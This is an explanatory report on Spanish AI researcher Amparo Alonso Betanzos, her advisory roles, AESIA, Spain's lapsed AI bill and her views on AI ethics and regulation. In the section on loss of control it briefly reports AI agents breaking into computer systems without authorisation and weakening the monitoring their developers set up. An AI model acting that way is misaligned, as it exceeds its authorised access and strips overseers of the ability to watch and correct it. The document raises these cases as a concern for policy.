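# Amparo Alonso Betanzos on AI ethics and regulation in Spain

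## Who is Amparo Alonso Betanzos, and what part has she had in Spanish AI policy?

María Amparo Alonso Betanzos is a Spanish computer scientist who works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn patterns from data. She holds a chair in computer science and artificial intelligence at the University of A Coruña, in Galicia, and does her research at CITIC, the university's centre for information and communications technology. From 2013 to 2021 she was president of the Spanish Association for Artificial Intelligence (AEPIA), a scientific society. Since 2018 she has sat on several expert bodies that advise the Spanish government. The latest is a committee of the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), which is based in A Coruña.

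Alonso Betanzos led AEPIA for eight years, until 2021, though many web pages still introduce her as its president. *Inteligencia Artificial verde y responsable* (2024), the Real Academia de Ciencias' invitation to one of her lectures, gives the dates, as does the biography that La Moncloa, the Spanish prime minister's office, published in April 2026. AEPIA makes no rules and has no public authority, but leading it made her a visible spokeswoman for the field, which probably helps explain why ministries kept calling on her.

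Her standing comes from her research. According to *María Amparo Alonso Betanzos*, her profile at NTNU, the Norwegian university where she has a second professorship in the psychology department, she has published more than 200 articles and other works and taken part in over 30 research projects. She won the Spanish Helena Rubinstein-UNESCO award for women in science in 1998, and later several Galician prizes. In July 2026 she won the José García Santesmases prize, the national informatics award for a scientific career, which the Scientific Society of Informatics of Spain and the BBVA Foundation give jointly. *La catedrática de la UDC Amparo Alonso, Premio Nacional de Informática* (Rivas Núñez, 2026) reports that the jury singled out her teaching and her work on scalable, explainable and sustainable AI. The jury also mentioned her efforts to promote the discipline, the part of its reasoning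 closest to her public role.

### The advisory posts

According to her official biographies, Alonso Betanzos's role in Spanish AI policy began in 2018. She was a member of the AI working group at the Ministry of Science, Innovation and Universities while it helped draft Spain's strategy for AI research, development and innovation. Such a strategy sets priorities for public spending and places no obligations on companies.

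Alonso Betanzos joined the AI Advisory Council (CAIA), the expert council that advises the ministry in charge of digital policy, in 2020. The government published its first full national AI strategy in December of that year. She stayed on the council until 2025, according to La Moncloa; an undated NTNU profile that still lists her as a member is out of date. The minister and the cabinet make the decisions on which CAIA advises. CAIA is separate from the International Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, a group of foreign and Spanish experts that the ministry first convened in June 2024. Teinteresa's *España constituye el Consejo Asesor Internacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) describes that meeting and dates the cabinet's approval of the second national AI strategy to 14 May 2024. The second strategy covers training, research, innovation and the ethical use of AI in the public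 and private sectors.

Two appointments in 2023 had less to do with AI policy. She joined the Spanish Research Ethics Committee, a consultative body under the science ministry that deals with professional ethics in all research. In October the Royal Academy of Exact, Physical and Natural Sciences made her a corresponding member, an academic honour with no role in government. In her reception lecture in March 2024, she argued for "green and responsible" AI. She was also on the team that advised on HispanIA 2040, a report by the government's foresight office.

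These bodies are all advisory. Her influence has come through advice that ministers were free to ignore, and a list of her memberships doesn't show how much of it they took or which of a dozen colleagues it came from.

### The Ideas Laboratory

Alonso Betanzos is now on the advisory committee of AESIA's Ideas Laboratory, a forum for discussing the social effects of AI that the agency presented in A Coruña on 9 April 2026. The launch press release from the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, *La AESIA crea su Laboratorio de Ideas* (2026), says the committee will "co-lead" the Laboratory with its management. However, it describes the committee's task as reflecting and proposing initiatives, and announces no power over inspections or fines.

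AESIA's *Comité Asesor del Laboratorio de Ideas en IA* has 27 members in four groups. Nine are academics, including Alonso Betanzos and her A Coruña colleague Verónica Bolón Canedo, who was AEPIA's secretary in the last years of Alonso Betanzos's presidency. The academics are the only group whose members all sit in their own name. Six members come from public bodies such as the data protection agency, the OECD and UNESCO, and five represent business associations. Seven represent "social agents", including the two largest trade unions, a consumer federation, an internet users' association and two European think tanks. The chair is Senén Barro, an AI researcher from Santiago de Compostela.

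The management is a separate group of seven officials, four of them from AESIA. The Women's Institute, the state body for equality between women and men, has a permanent observer.

For the first year the Laboratory chose four subjects:

- **The image and dignity of women.** With the Women's Institute, members look for ways to stop AI from amplifying gender bias, and to protect women from manipulated images and digital violence.
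- **Disinformation.** This covers deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound or video) and automated propaganda, with public trust as the thing at stake.
- **Children.** The aim is a digital environment in which algorithms do not manipulate minors or lead them to harmful content.
- **Work.** Here the question is how to manage changes in employment so that productivity gains come with social protection and new jobs.

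All four concern harm to people from existing uses of AI. They do not include energy use, a long-standing interest of Alonso Betanzos.

### The EU rules and the Spanish supervisor

AESIA exists because of European law. The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, applies directly in every member state and sets duties according to the risk of a system's use. *Guía para la adopción ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), a handbook for civil servants from Spain's Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, follows the usual division into four classes. The Act bans some uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It allows high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, if the provider manages risks, documents the system, checks its data and makes human oversight possible. A third class carries transparency duties, so that people can know when they are talking to a chatbot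 or looking at a synthetic image. Everything else, from spam filters to most video games, is largely free of specific duties. General-purpose models, the large systems that underlie chatbots, have separate rules.

These duties take effect in stages. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules for new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would delay them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. The August 2026 date given in many older guides is therefore not reliable.

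The Spanish government founded AESIA by royal decree in 2023, before the Act was final, and the agency started work in June 2024 under Ignasi Belda. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, its statutory tasks include supervising high-risk systems and assessing the ethical and social impact of AI. A second decree in 2023 set up a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which firms test high-risk systems under official supervision and learn what compliance would require. The pilot led to 16 guides on matters such as data quality, human oversight and security, which AESIA published in February 2026. The guides are not binding, but they show small firms what "risk management" is supposed to look like, and the Commission can draw on them for its own guidelines.

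The agency is still small. In August 2025 it had around 30 staff, working in temporary rooms lent by the city council (AESIA, 2025). In December 2025 its governing council replaced Belda with Alberto Gago, a former European Commission official who had worked on the sandbox and on the agency's founding. In its announcement, *Alberto Gago, new director of the Spanish Agency for Artificial Intelligence Supervision* (2025), the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital forecast that the agency would have 55 employees by the following quarter.

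Gago was still the agency's director on 20 September 2026, when he rejected the idea that AI was out of control, as reported in Europa Press' *El director de la Aesia rechaza que la IA esté "desbocada"* (2026). By then the agency was also advising other governments. Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026) reports that it received Polish and Lithuanian officials that month as part of a European project on applying the Act.

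El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) probably overstates what AESIA could do in practice when it says the agency has had full power since August 2025 to impose penalties of up to €35 million. The Act's chapter on penalties did begin to apply that month, and €35 million is the fixed sum in its ceiling for banned practices. But the Act leaves each country to name its market surveillance authorities, which inspect systems in use and order corrections, and to write its own penalty rules. On 1 August 2025 AESIA wrote that it "will be designated" as such an authority and that it was meanwhile monitoring the market for systems that might fall under the bans. Ten months later the designation was still in a bill before parliament.

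Neither AESIA's review of its first year nor the ministry's statement on the change of director mentions a fine. Better documented cases come from the data protection agency (AEPD), which enforces privacy law and can act without an AI statute. It fined the national football league €1 million in December 2024 over biometric recognition at stadium entrances. *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA* (2026), an AEPD notice of 23 September, reports a formal warning to a company that was considering an AI tool to screen job applicants, which is clearly a high-risk use under the AI Act.

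### The bill that lapsed

Spain still lacked the organic law "for the good use and governance of AI". The cabinet approved a first draft on 11 March 2025, and ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) noted that parliament's gazette published the full bill in June 2026. The consultancy Management Solutions reviewed its contents in *Draft Organic Law on the Good Use and Governance of AI* (2026).

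The bill divided supervision by subject among AESIA, the AEPD and its regional counterparts, the judiciary's governing council, the Bank of Spain, and the securities and insurance regulators. AESIA would have supervised the areas the bill assigned to it and any that no other authority covered. It would also have chaired a coordinating committee, acted as Spain's single point of contact with Brussels, and run the sandbox that the Act requires of each member state. Citizens would have submitted complaints through a single AESIA portal, and the agency would have had ten working days to pass each one to the right authority.

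For companies the bill graded the fines:

| Infringement | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Other very serious infringements, such as failing to report a serious incident | €15 million or 3% |
| Serious infringements, such as obstructing an inspection | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Minor infringements, such as formal errors in documents | €500,000 or 0.5% |

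Within central government, each public body would have had to name an AI officer, and a public-sector inventory would have listed the AI systems officials use in administrative procedures, with exceptions for areas such as defence and security.

None of this became law. In early October 2026 the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, called an early election for 29 November. In *Presupuestos, asilo o Estatuto Marco sanitario*, Caballero (2026) listed the AI bill among the measures that the election stopped. Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026) counted 89 government bills and 220 other proposals that lapsed when parliament was dissolved, and explained that parliament will debate them again only if someone reintroduces them, restarting the procedure.

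The AI Act still applies in Spain without the bill, as do privacy and labour law. Employers, for instance, must tell workers' representatives about the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions. Galicia has had its own law on AI in the regional administration since April 2025. The bill's lapse leaves open who enforces the AI Act's specific duties, and with what penalties.

The conservative People's Party won the 2026 general election and can reach an absolute majority with Vox, a party further to the right, according to Europa Press' *El PP gana las elecciones y suma mayoría absoluta con Vox* (2026). On 30 November, El Plural's *Elecciones generales 2026, en directo* (2026) reported that the parties still had to negotiate a pact and hold a vote to install a government. The new cabinet will have to decide whether to revive the bill. It will also choose the next secretary of state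 for digitalisation and AI. The current one, María González Veracruz, is AESIA's president and is listed first among the Ideas Laboratory's management.

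## What does she see as the main ethical problems of AI?

Alonso Betanzos set out her concerns most fully in *Navigating the Ethical and Societal Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an essay for general readers in the journal of the Royal Academy of Exact, Physical and Natural Sciences. She submitted it in September 2024, a few weeks after the EU AI Act entered into force. The essay surveys existing research, and much of it is hopeful. She expects AI to help develop drugs, bring cheap medical advice and teaching to places that have little of either, and help against climate change. The risks she describes arise when people develop or use AI irresponsibly.

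She starts from the European Commission's 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* and names six concerns: data privacy and security, bias and discrimination, transparency and explainability, responsibility and accountability, environmental sustainability, and social impact and justice. In her abstract, she also mentions surveillance and malicious uses such as deepfakes and autonomous weapons. She gives no separate heading to these, or to two of the Commission's seven requirements, human oversight and technical safety. She mentions oversight only when noting that some regulations leave final decisions to human experts.

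Privacy comes first because today's AI learns from data. By her figures, the world produced about 120 zettabytes (120 trillion gigabytes) of data in 2023, and the volume doubles every two years. Some of this is medical or financial. She wants companies to use personal data only for purposes the person has agreed to, and to protect it from intruders. She gives the example of a cancer survivor whose records leak, which might lead an insurer to refuse cover. In an October 2026 interview with the Vigo newspaper Atlántico, *Amparo Alonso* (Baena, 2026), she said that control of personal data also depends on individual responsibility. That is fair for social media posts, but the cancer survivor cannot secure a hospital's database.

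### The hospital algorithm

Bias is a systematic error in data or in a model that leads to worse results for some people than for others. She writes that algorithms learn from records of an unequal world and can repeat or worsen old discrimination in hiring, lending, policing and medicine. She cites face recognition, which makes more mistakes with women and darker-skinned people and has contributed to wrongful arrests. In an undated interview with the insurer MAPFRE, she also recalled an Amazon recruiting algorithm that treated the scarcity of women's CVs as a sign that women were less able.

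Her most detailed case is an American hospital algorithm that favoured white patients. The original study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues), appeared in *Science* in October 2019. The researchers had access that outsiders rarely get to the inputs, outputs and stated objective of a commercial program used across the United States. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital.

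The hospital ran a programme that gave patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places were expensive, so it used the algorithm to find the patients with the greatest need. The algorithm calculated a risk score from a year of insurance claims, including age, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

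But the score predicted how much the patient would cost the following year. Sicker people usually cost more, but cost is a poor measure of need when equally sick people receive different amounts of care. Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, for reasons that probably include poverty, distance from care, distrust and discrimination by doctors. They therefore got lower scores than equally sick white patients. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

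The usual test for this kind of bias is calibration, which requires that Black and white patients with the same risk score have the same outcome on average. The algorithm was roughly calibrated for cost but badly miscalibrated for health. To estimate the effect of this bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at the threshold. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

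They then trained three new models in the same way, changing only what each one predicted, and looked at the patients whom each model placed in the top 3%:

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
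| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, with only a modest loss in the ability to find expensive ones.

Alonso Betanzos is right on the main point, that spending was a bad measure of need. However, she calls spending an "input parameter", when the problem was that the model was predicting it. Past costs were also among the inputs, but removing them would probably have left most of the bias, because the model would still have been predicting costs from the other inputs. She also writes that the bias fell by 80% once people had identified it. The study reports an 84% reduction, but only in an experiment. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, and the researchers then worked with it on a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost. They hoped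 to build the improvement into a later version. Her bibliography lists a 2023 review of bias in medical AI but not the 2019 study, which may explain the slips.

The details also affect how well the case supports her remedies, which are audits, more diverse data and explainable decisions. It strongly supports audits but gives much less support to diverse data, since more records of Black patients would only have made the model predict their lower costs more precisely. Human judgement didn't correct much of the problem either. Among the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among people with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking the sickest among them would have given 26.9%.

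### Opaque systems and the question of blame

In the essay, transparency means being able to know how a system works, including its data, algorithms and processes. Explainability means being able to give someone understandable reasons for a particular output, such as a refused loan. Alonso Betanzos worries that models have become more accurate by becoming more complex, so that even someone who can see a model's inputs and outputs can't say how one led to the other. She recommends simpler models where they work well enough, and otherwise techniques that give some insight into complex ones.

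The hospital case suggests that transparency can matter more. A patient could have received a truthful explanation ("the model predicts that your costs will be low") without learning that equally sick white patients got higher scores. The researchers found the bias because they could see what the algorithm predicted and compare it with thousands of medical records.

Her later work puts more weight on this sort of checking. In her chapter of *Ingeniería de la inteligencia artificial responsable* (Alonso Betanzos, Peña and colleagues, 2026), she argues that the usual accuracy scores don't measure discrimination, users' distrust or energy use. Researchers have many measures of fairness, she writes, but few objective and widely accepted ones for explainability or accountability, so regulators lack the tools to audit a system.

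She separates responsibility from accountability. Responsibility covers the duties of everyone involved. Developers should build safe and unbiased systems, the organisations that deploy them should follow the rules, and users should understand the systems' limits. Accountability is about who is liable when something goes wrong. She asks, for example, whether the programmer, the distributor, the maintenance technician or the driver should be liable if a self-driving car causes an accident.

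She illustrates this with a fatal crash in March 2018 but misstates the legal outcome. She says a court found an Uber driver guilty of negligent homicide because the car's emergency braking was off while it drove itself. Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, was never convicted of that crime. Billeaud and Snow (2023), in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, report that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but accepted a guilty plea to endangerment in July 2023. Vasquez received three years of supervised probation. Alonso Betanzos's footnote cites a newspaper article from May 2018, five years before the plea.

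The detail about the brakes is correct. According to federal investigators' preliminary findings, summarised in Fortune (2018), the car's sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact, and the software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. With 1.3 seconds left, it determined that emergency braking was needed, but the automatic brakes were off. The case against Vasquez did not rest on the brakes, though. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because of a mobile phone. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including weak risk assessment and a failure to deal with "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

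Prosecutors had by then said that Uber was not criminally liable, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). What actually happened supports her point better than her own version does, because investigators faulted both the company and the driver, but only the driver received a criminal sentence.

### Inequality, work and education

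Her two remaining concerns are the environment and social impact and justice. The environmental concern is the electricity and water that large models consume, a problem she also works on as a researcher. Under social impact and justice, she writes mainly about inequality between countries. Rich countries have the computing power, money and experts, and they attract talented people from poorer countries, which then have to import their technology. Poorer countries also lack local data, and models trained on other people's data may work badly for them. She proposes international partnerships, shared resources and investment in local training. The argument is plausible, but she gives no measured example like the hospital case. She told MAPFRE much the same about any country that neglects research, saying that it will have to buy its technology and that "others are going to decide for you".

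On jobs, she relies largely on the International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose 2024 study estimated that AI would affect about 40% of jobs worldwide, with up to 60% affected in advanced economies, 40% in emerging ones and 26% in low-income countries. These figures measure exposure, meaning that AI could do or assist with a good part of the work, and are not forecasts of unemployment. She says AI will replace some jobs and complement others. She expects routine data processing and assembly-line work to be worst affected, but stresses that AI, unlike earlier waves of automation, also affects highly qualified people. She also cites a warning from the International Labour Organization that women could lose more because so many of them work in administration.

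She lists programming among the fields likely to gain new kinds of jobs, a prediction that has held up less well. When she wrote, AI could help a programmer with pieces of code. In late 2026 it often completes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and it writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Engineers there still direct and check the work, so this doesn't prove that programmers are losing jobs overall, but programming is no longer an obviously safe field. The IMF estimates also predate this change and may understate how much of a skilled job AI can do.

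She proposes education as the answer. She wants schools to concentrate on communication, critical thinking and creativity, and universities to teach deeper science and technology alongside ethics, in courses that cross disciplines. She also says workers will need retraining throughout their careers. This advice depends less than her job forecasts on guessing which occupations will grow, but the essay offers no evidence on how well retraining works. She also cares about who gets the technical education, and told MAPFRE that the share of women among her students had fallen from about 30% when she began as a professor to 12%. She attributed the drop to upbringing and to stereotypes in films and novels.

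In medicine, she expects AI to assist people rather than replace them. She said in the same interview that doctors will have time to look patients in the eye if machines take over other tasks.

### General AI and loss of control

Alonso Betanzos uses "general AI" to mean systems that can learn, adapt and apply knowledge across a broad range of tasks as well as humans can. In 2023, researchers who had experimented with GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, suggested that it could count as an early version. She called this "highly debatable". She wrote that such models were poor at connecting the different things they had learned and at generalising, reasoned too shallowly and had little common sense.

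That was a reasonable judgement of GPT-4, but it fits the models of late 2026 poorly, since they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They may still lack other abilities, but it is hard to argue that they can't reason deeply.

None of her six headings covers the possibility that people lose control of an AI system, so that it acts against their wishes and they can't reliably stop it. By September 2026 this was a mainstream worry in the Galician press. *Alarma global por el avance sin freno de la IA* (Vázquez Paredes, 2026) reported warnings from technology leaders that superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, might escape human control. Five days later, in El Español's *¿Es realmente peligrosa la inteligencia artificial?* (2026), Alonso Betanzos insisted that society must decide as soon as possible what kind of AI it wants, and that "we cannot let the tech companies run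 this". She meant control over companies, which fits her 2024 academy lecture. According to CITIC's *Amparo Alonso joins the Real Academia de Ciencias Exactas, Físicas y Naturales* (2024), she called AI simply a tool in that lecture and held society responsible for using it properly.

In October 2026 she told Atlántico that people should distinguish AI from Hollywood science fiction. Science fiction can give the impression that AI is somewhat uncontrolled, she said, "and that is not so", as Baena quotes her. AESIA's director had said something similar a month earlier.

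This is a fair remark about killer robots, but it is too reassuring as a description of AI in 2026. During the year, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into computer systems without authorisation, and some weakened the monitoring their developers had set up. An agent doesn't need a will of its own to do this; it can do so while pursuing a task that a person gave it. But "somewhat uncontrolled" describes such behaviour fairly well. The interview was short, and she may not have had these cases in mind.

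There is still a good case for putting present harms first. The hospital algorithm belonged to a class of tools that, by industry estimates, health systems applied to some 200 million Americans a year. Researchers could measure the harm and test a repair, which nobody can yet do for human extinction. Talk of distant catastrophe may also benefit AI companies. In Agencia SINC's *Distracción, 'marketing' y cero responsabilidades*, three Spanish AI experts call it a smokescreen for immediate problems. They want the recent hacks by language models to be called "cybercrimes" and the developers to be held legally responsible. The article's summary doesn't name the three, so the view should not be credited to Alonso Betanzos, but it is close to what she says about accountability.

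Her essay mentions neither of the two open letters of 2023, one asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and the other warning of extinction. A person can doubt that GPT-4 was close to general intelligence and still support a pause, or oppose one for unrelated reasons, so her position on the letters is unclear.

Agents are already breaking into computers, so concern for present harms is not a reason to set loss of control aside. Her six concerns cover part of this problem. Audits might catch a dangerous tendency before release, and liability would give developers a reason to look for one. But neither stops an agent that is already misbehaving. That requires someone who is watching and able to intervene, and the Uber crash shows that this can fail badly when the person watching has come to trust the machine.

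## How does she think AI should be regulated, and what does she say of Spain's approach?

Alonso Betanzos wants ethical rules to be imposed on AI companies from outside and governments to coordinate those rules internationally. She usually explains her position by comparing China, where the state controls AI, with the United States, where large companies do, and Europe, which puts more weight on citizens' rights.

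### China, the United States and Europe

She has been making this comparison for about five years. The earliest version is in an undated interview with MAPFRE, which probably dates from late 2021, because it describes a September 2021 conference as past and her as still the chair of AEPIA. She repeated the comparison in her academy lecture of March 2024, which CITIC summarised. She then compared the three legal systems in her essay, and made the comparison again in October 2026, when Baena interviewed her for Atlántico.

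| | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPFRE, probably late 2021 | In the lead, with huge public investment; the government decides on privacy and facial recognition | Second; companies invest much more than the government | Third; a more ethical approach, with less money but plenty of talent |
| Lecture, March 2024 | Leads investment | Second; home of the main companies | Third; wants AI to serve citizens and favours regulation |
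| Essay, September 2024 | Rules on recommender systems and generative AI | No binding federal law, but a presidential order and some state laws | The AI Act, with duties that depend on risk |
| Atlántico, October 2026 | Under government control | Large companies "of Trump's circle" | Small companies, concerned with ethical regulation |

Her view of who holds power in each place has hardly changed, but she no longer ranks the places. The ranking was doubtful anyway. According to her own essay, private investors put €62.5 billion into AI in the United States in 2023, €7.3 billion in China, and €9 billion in the EU and the United Kingdom together. Chinese public spending would narrow the gap, but she gives no figure for it.

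Her view of the United States has changed more. In the essay she thought that the presidential order of October 2023 had borrowed many ideas from the EU. She pointed to a new law in Colorado and several bills in California, and concluded that nations were "starting to align on key principles". This was reasonable at the time, but California's governor vetoed the bill on testing the most powerful models a few days after she submitted the essay, and President Trump revoked the federal order in January 2025.

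By October 2026 she was worried about Americans who want the industry to regulate itself. Baena, paraphrasing her, calls this a "danger", then quotes her directly: "they even want to change its name to 'superintelligence'". An executive order of 29 September had indeed told US federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", though it left the legal definition unchanged. She didn't tell Atlántico why the name matters. Perhaps she thinks it makes a tool sound like something ordinary law can't reach.

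### Her case for outside rules

Her argument, spread over several texts, begins with data. She told MAPFRE that Europe has stronger data protection because Europeans believe that data belong to citizens, whereas in the United States they belong to companies. "Belong" is imprecise, since EU law lets people see, correct and sometimes delete their personal data but doesn't make them owners. Those rights are still enough for her argument, because if people keep a claim on their data after a company collects it, the company can't be the only one to decide how that information is used.

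She told Atlántico that "more ethics" must regulate companies' research, to ensure unbiased development and democratic access. Speaking to MAPFRE, she recalled scandals, such as Facebook's, over the sale of customers' data without their consent, as well as Amazon's biased recruiting algorithm. She also acknowledged that companies were taking privacy more seriously.

The Amazon case supports her argument less than it seems to, because the company's own staff found the problem and Amazon dropped the tool. The hospital algorithm in her essay is stronger evidence, because it took outsiders to find the bias. The hospitals that bought the program had little reason to look for a harm that didn't show up in their costs. Self-regulation is least likely to work when the people harmed are not the customers.

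In her 2026 chapter, however, Alonso Betanzos warns that people can hardly govern what they cannot measure. This makes public regulation difficult, but it is a bigger problem for self-regulation, because a company that writes its own rules can also choose measures that it will pass.

She argues in the essay that if countries write different rules, companies will face different duties in different places, and the world's AI industry may split into separate regulatory regions. In the long term, she therefore wants international cooperation, and cites the work of UNESCO and the standards body ISO, a UN resolution, and a code of conduct agreed by the G7 countries. In the short term, she wants action on specific problems, including privacy, data ownership, bias and transparency.

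This is the weakest part of the argument. The UN resolution and the G7 code carry no penalties, so a company can endorse them and change little, which is close to the self-regulation she criticises. Governments could also end the fragmentation by agreeing on very weak rules, which would suit companies but leave people's data unprotected.

Rules might also converge without a treaty. The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that the great powers export their models of digital governance to other countries, according to a presentation by Fundación Carolina (2026), a Spanish foundation. A company that must follow European law to sell in Europe may find it simpler to follow the same rules elsewhere. That would give Europe influence abroad, as long as companies think its market is worth the trouble.

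Alonso Betanzos doesn't think rules are enough. Her warning that countries without research let others decide for them applies to Europe too. A law can keep a harmful system off the market or set conditions for its sale, but it can't produce a better one. In slides on "frugal" AI, which works with limited resources, she discusses the economic cost of large models and then its geopolitical consequences, and lists technological sovereignty and democracy among her concerns. If only a few companies can afford to build the leading models, other countries can regulate how people use them but have little say in what gets built.

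### Does the comparison fit 2026?

The three-way scheme is common in the literature. Fundación Carolina uses a similar one: capitalist self-regulation in the United States, "techno-authoritarianism" in China, and comprehensive regulation to protect rights in the EU. But it also distinguishes contests between states from contests between governments and technology companies, and in 2026 the two no longer match closely. Alonso Betanzos mainly compares states, though her remark to El Español that tech companies must not run AI concerns the second kind of contest.

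The American government fits her description well. Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The White House relies on voluntary commitments instead. According to Reuters, six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. This is still largely self-regulation, although using outside auditors is better than having companies check themselves.

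The companies fit this description less well. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, asked for legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something closer to self-regulation, in which the laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape the rules in its own favor.

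So at least one large American company wants binding rules that Washington is resisting, which makes "companies of Trump's circle" too simple a description. Her distrust may still be justified, because a company that asks for a law usually has views on how to write it, and strict duties can be easier for a rich laboratory to meet than for a new competitor.

China's digital sector is also less uniform than the phrase "under government control" suggests. Real Instituto Elcano's *DeepSeek y Trump 2.0* (2025) describes the start-up DeepSeek as a significant exception in that sector, though not fully detached from the state. The Chinese government may make the final decision on what companies release without directing how they develop it.

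Europe still has the most comprehensive AI law of the three, but it is less committed to enforcing that law on time than Alonso Betanzos's description implies. Csernatoni (2025) warned in *The EU's AI Power Play* that the EU's shift towards deregulation could weaken democratic oversight and the EU's credibility in setting norms. Six months later, the European Commission proposed delaying most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

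### Do European rules cost too much?

The usual objection to her position is that Europe is protecting its citizens at the expense of its industry. Gabriel Macanás, a professor of civil law at the University of Murcia, raised it in A Coruña in October 2024 while presenting his book on who should pay for damage caused by AI. He said that Europe was far behind other powers and that protecting citizens must not make it uncompetitive, according to Cátedra Fundación Inade – UDC's *La Inteligencia Artificial ya está aquí* (2024).

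Alonso Betanzos sat on the panel at that forum with AESIA's then director, another AI professor, a cyber-risk consultant and an insurance lawyer. The organisers credit the speakers jointly with the view that AI will improve people's lives, as electricity and the internet did, and that neither its risks nor regulation can hold back its advance. She had compared AI to electricity herself in her academy lecture, but the claim about regulation is the panel's and the remark about competitiveness is Macanás's.

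The forum also discussed how to compensate victims. Insurance was the favoured answer, although insurers struggle to price harms that have never happened. Another idea was to give AI systems legal personality so that they could pay compensation, but someone would have to fund them. Both proposals relate to Alonso Betanzos's question about who is liable when a system fails, but the organisers do not attribute either to her.

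Her figures help to test the competitiveness objection. She writes that the EU received €32.5 billion in AI investment between 2018 and the third quarter of 2023, while the United States received €120 billion. The AI Act came later, so it can't have caused that gap directly. Older privacy rules and investors' expectations of the new law, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, may have contributed.

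A financial explanation is at least as plausible. *Europe’s AI moment* (2026), from OMFIF, a central banking and finance think tank, blames fragmented capital markets that depend heavily on banks. American venture capital investors can absorb the losses from backing ten companies to find one that transforms an industry, while European investors struggle to do so. If this is right, a single European capital market would help AI companies more than a weaker AI Act would.

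The Spanish government goes further and argues that regulation helps. The digital minister, Óscar López, says in Digital Watch's undated report *Spanish minister says AI regulation boosts competitiveness and trust* that clear rules build trust and that trust is becoming a key factor in AI adoption. He cites OpenAI's decision to open its first office in Spain. That decision shows that regulation didn't keep the company away, but it is weak evidence that regulation attracted it, since the AI Act applies equally in every other EU country.

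Alonso Betanzos argues similarly in her essay that trust and sustainable growth in the industry depend on companies' compliance with the new rules. Like the minister, she offers no measurement of the effect. Her description of European AI as the work of small companies also gives the objection some force, because a fixed compliance cost is a greater burden for a firm of ten people than for Google. Spain's sandbox and practical guides are a sensible response, though they only reduce this cost.

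### AESIA and the national strategy

She speaks more warmly and less critically of Spain than of the United States. In December 2022 the Spanish cabinet chose A Coruña from 16 candidates as the seat of AESIA. ESMARTCITY's *A Coruña albergará sede Agencia Española Supervisión Inteligencia Artificial* (2022) lists official reasons including spreading public bodies around the country and attracting skilled people to Galicia.

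Alonso Betanzos welcomed the choice. In an interview with her own research centre, CITIC (2023), she said that people in the street had been visibly excited and that "we should feel proud" of the universities' work. She also praised the city, provincial and regional governments for working together. She added that sustainability was one of AESIA's priorities, and that this would help to put CITIC's work "on the global technology map".

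These were hopes for an agency that had not yet started work. AESIA began its activity in A Coruña only in February 2025, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Function's *The AESIA begins its on-site activity in the city of A Coruña* (2025). The interview is therefore weak evidence of how she rates AESIA's supervision.

EU law is an obstacle to her hopes for sustainability. One of her slides on EU regulation cites an article from the European Parliament's 2023 negotiating text that would have made providers of base models follow standards for reducing their energy use. The final AI Act calls for developers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption, and leaves most other environmental commitments to voluntary codes. The Commission, not AESIA, enforces the rules on those models, so AESIA can promote efficient AI but has little power to require it.

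Alonso Betanzos presented her work on responsible AI when Ignasi Belda, the agency's first director, visited her research centre, according to *UDC's ICT Research Center welcomes AESIA Director Ignasi Belda*. Belda, not Alonso Betanzos, said during the visit that AI governance in Europe "is being shaped" from A Coruña, which overstates the role of such a small agency.

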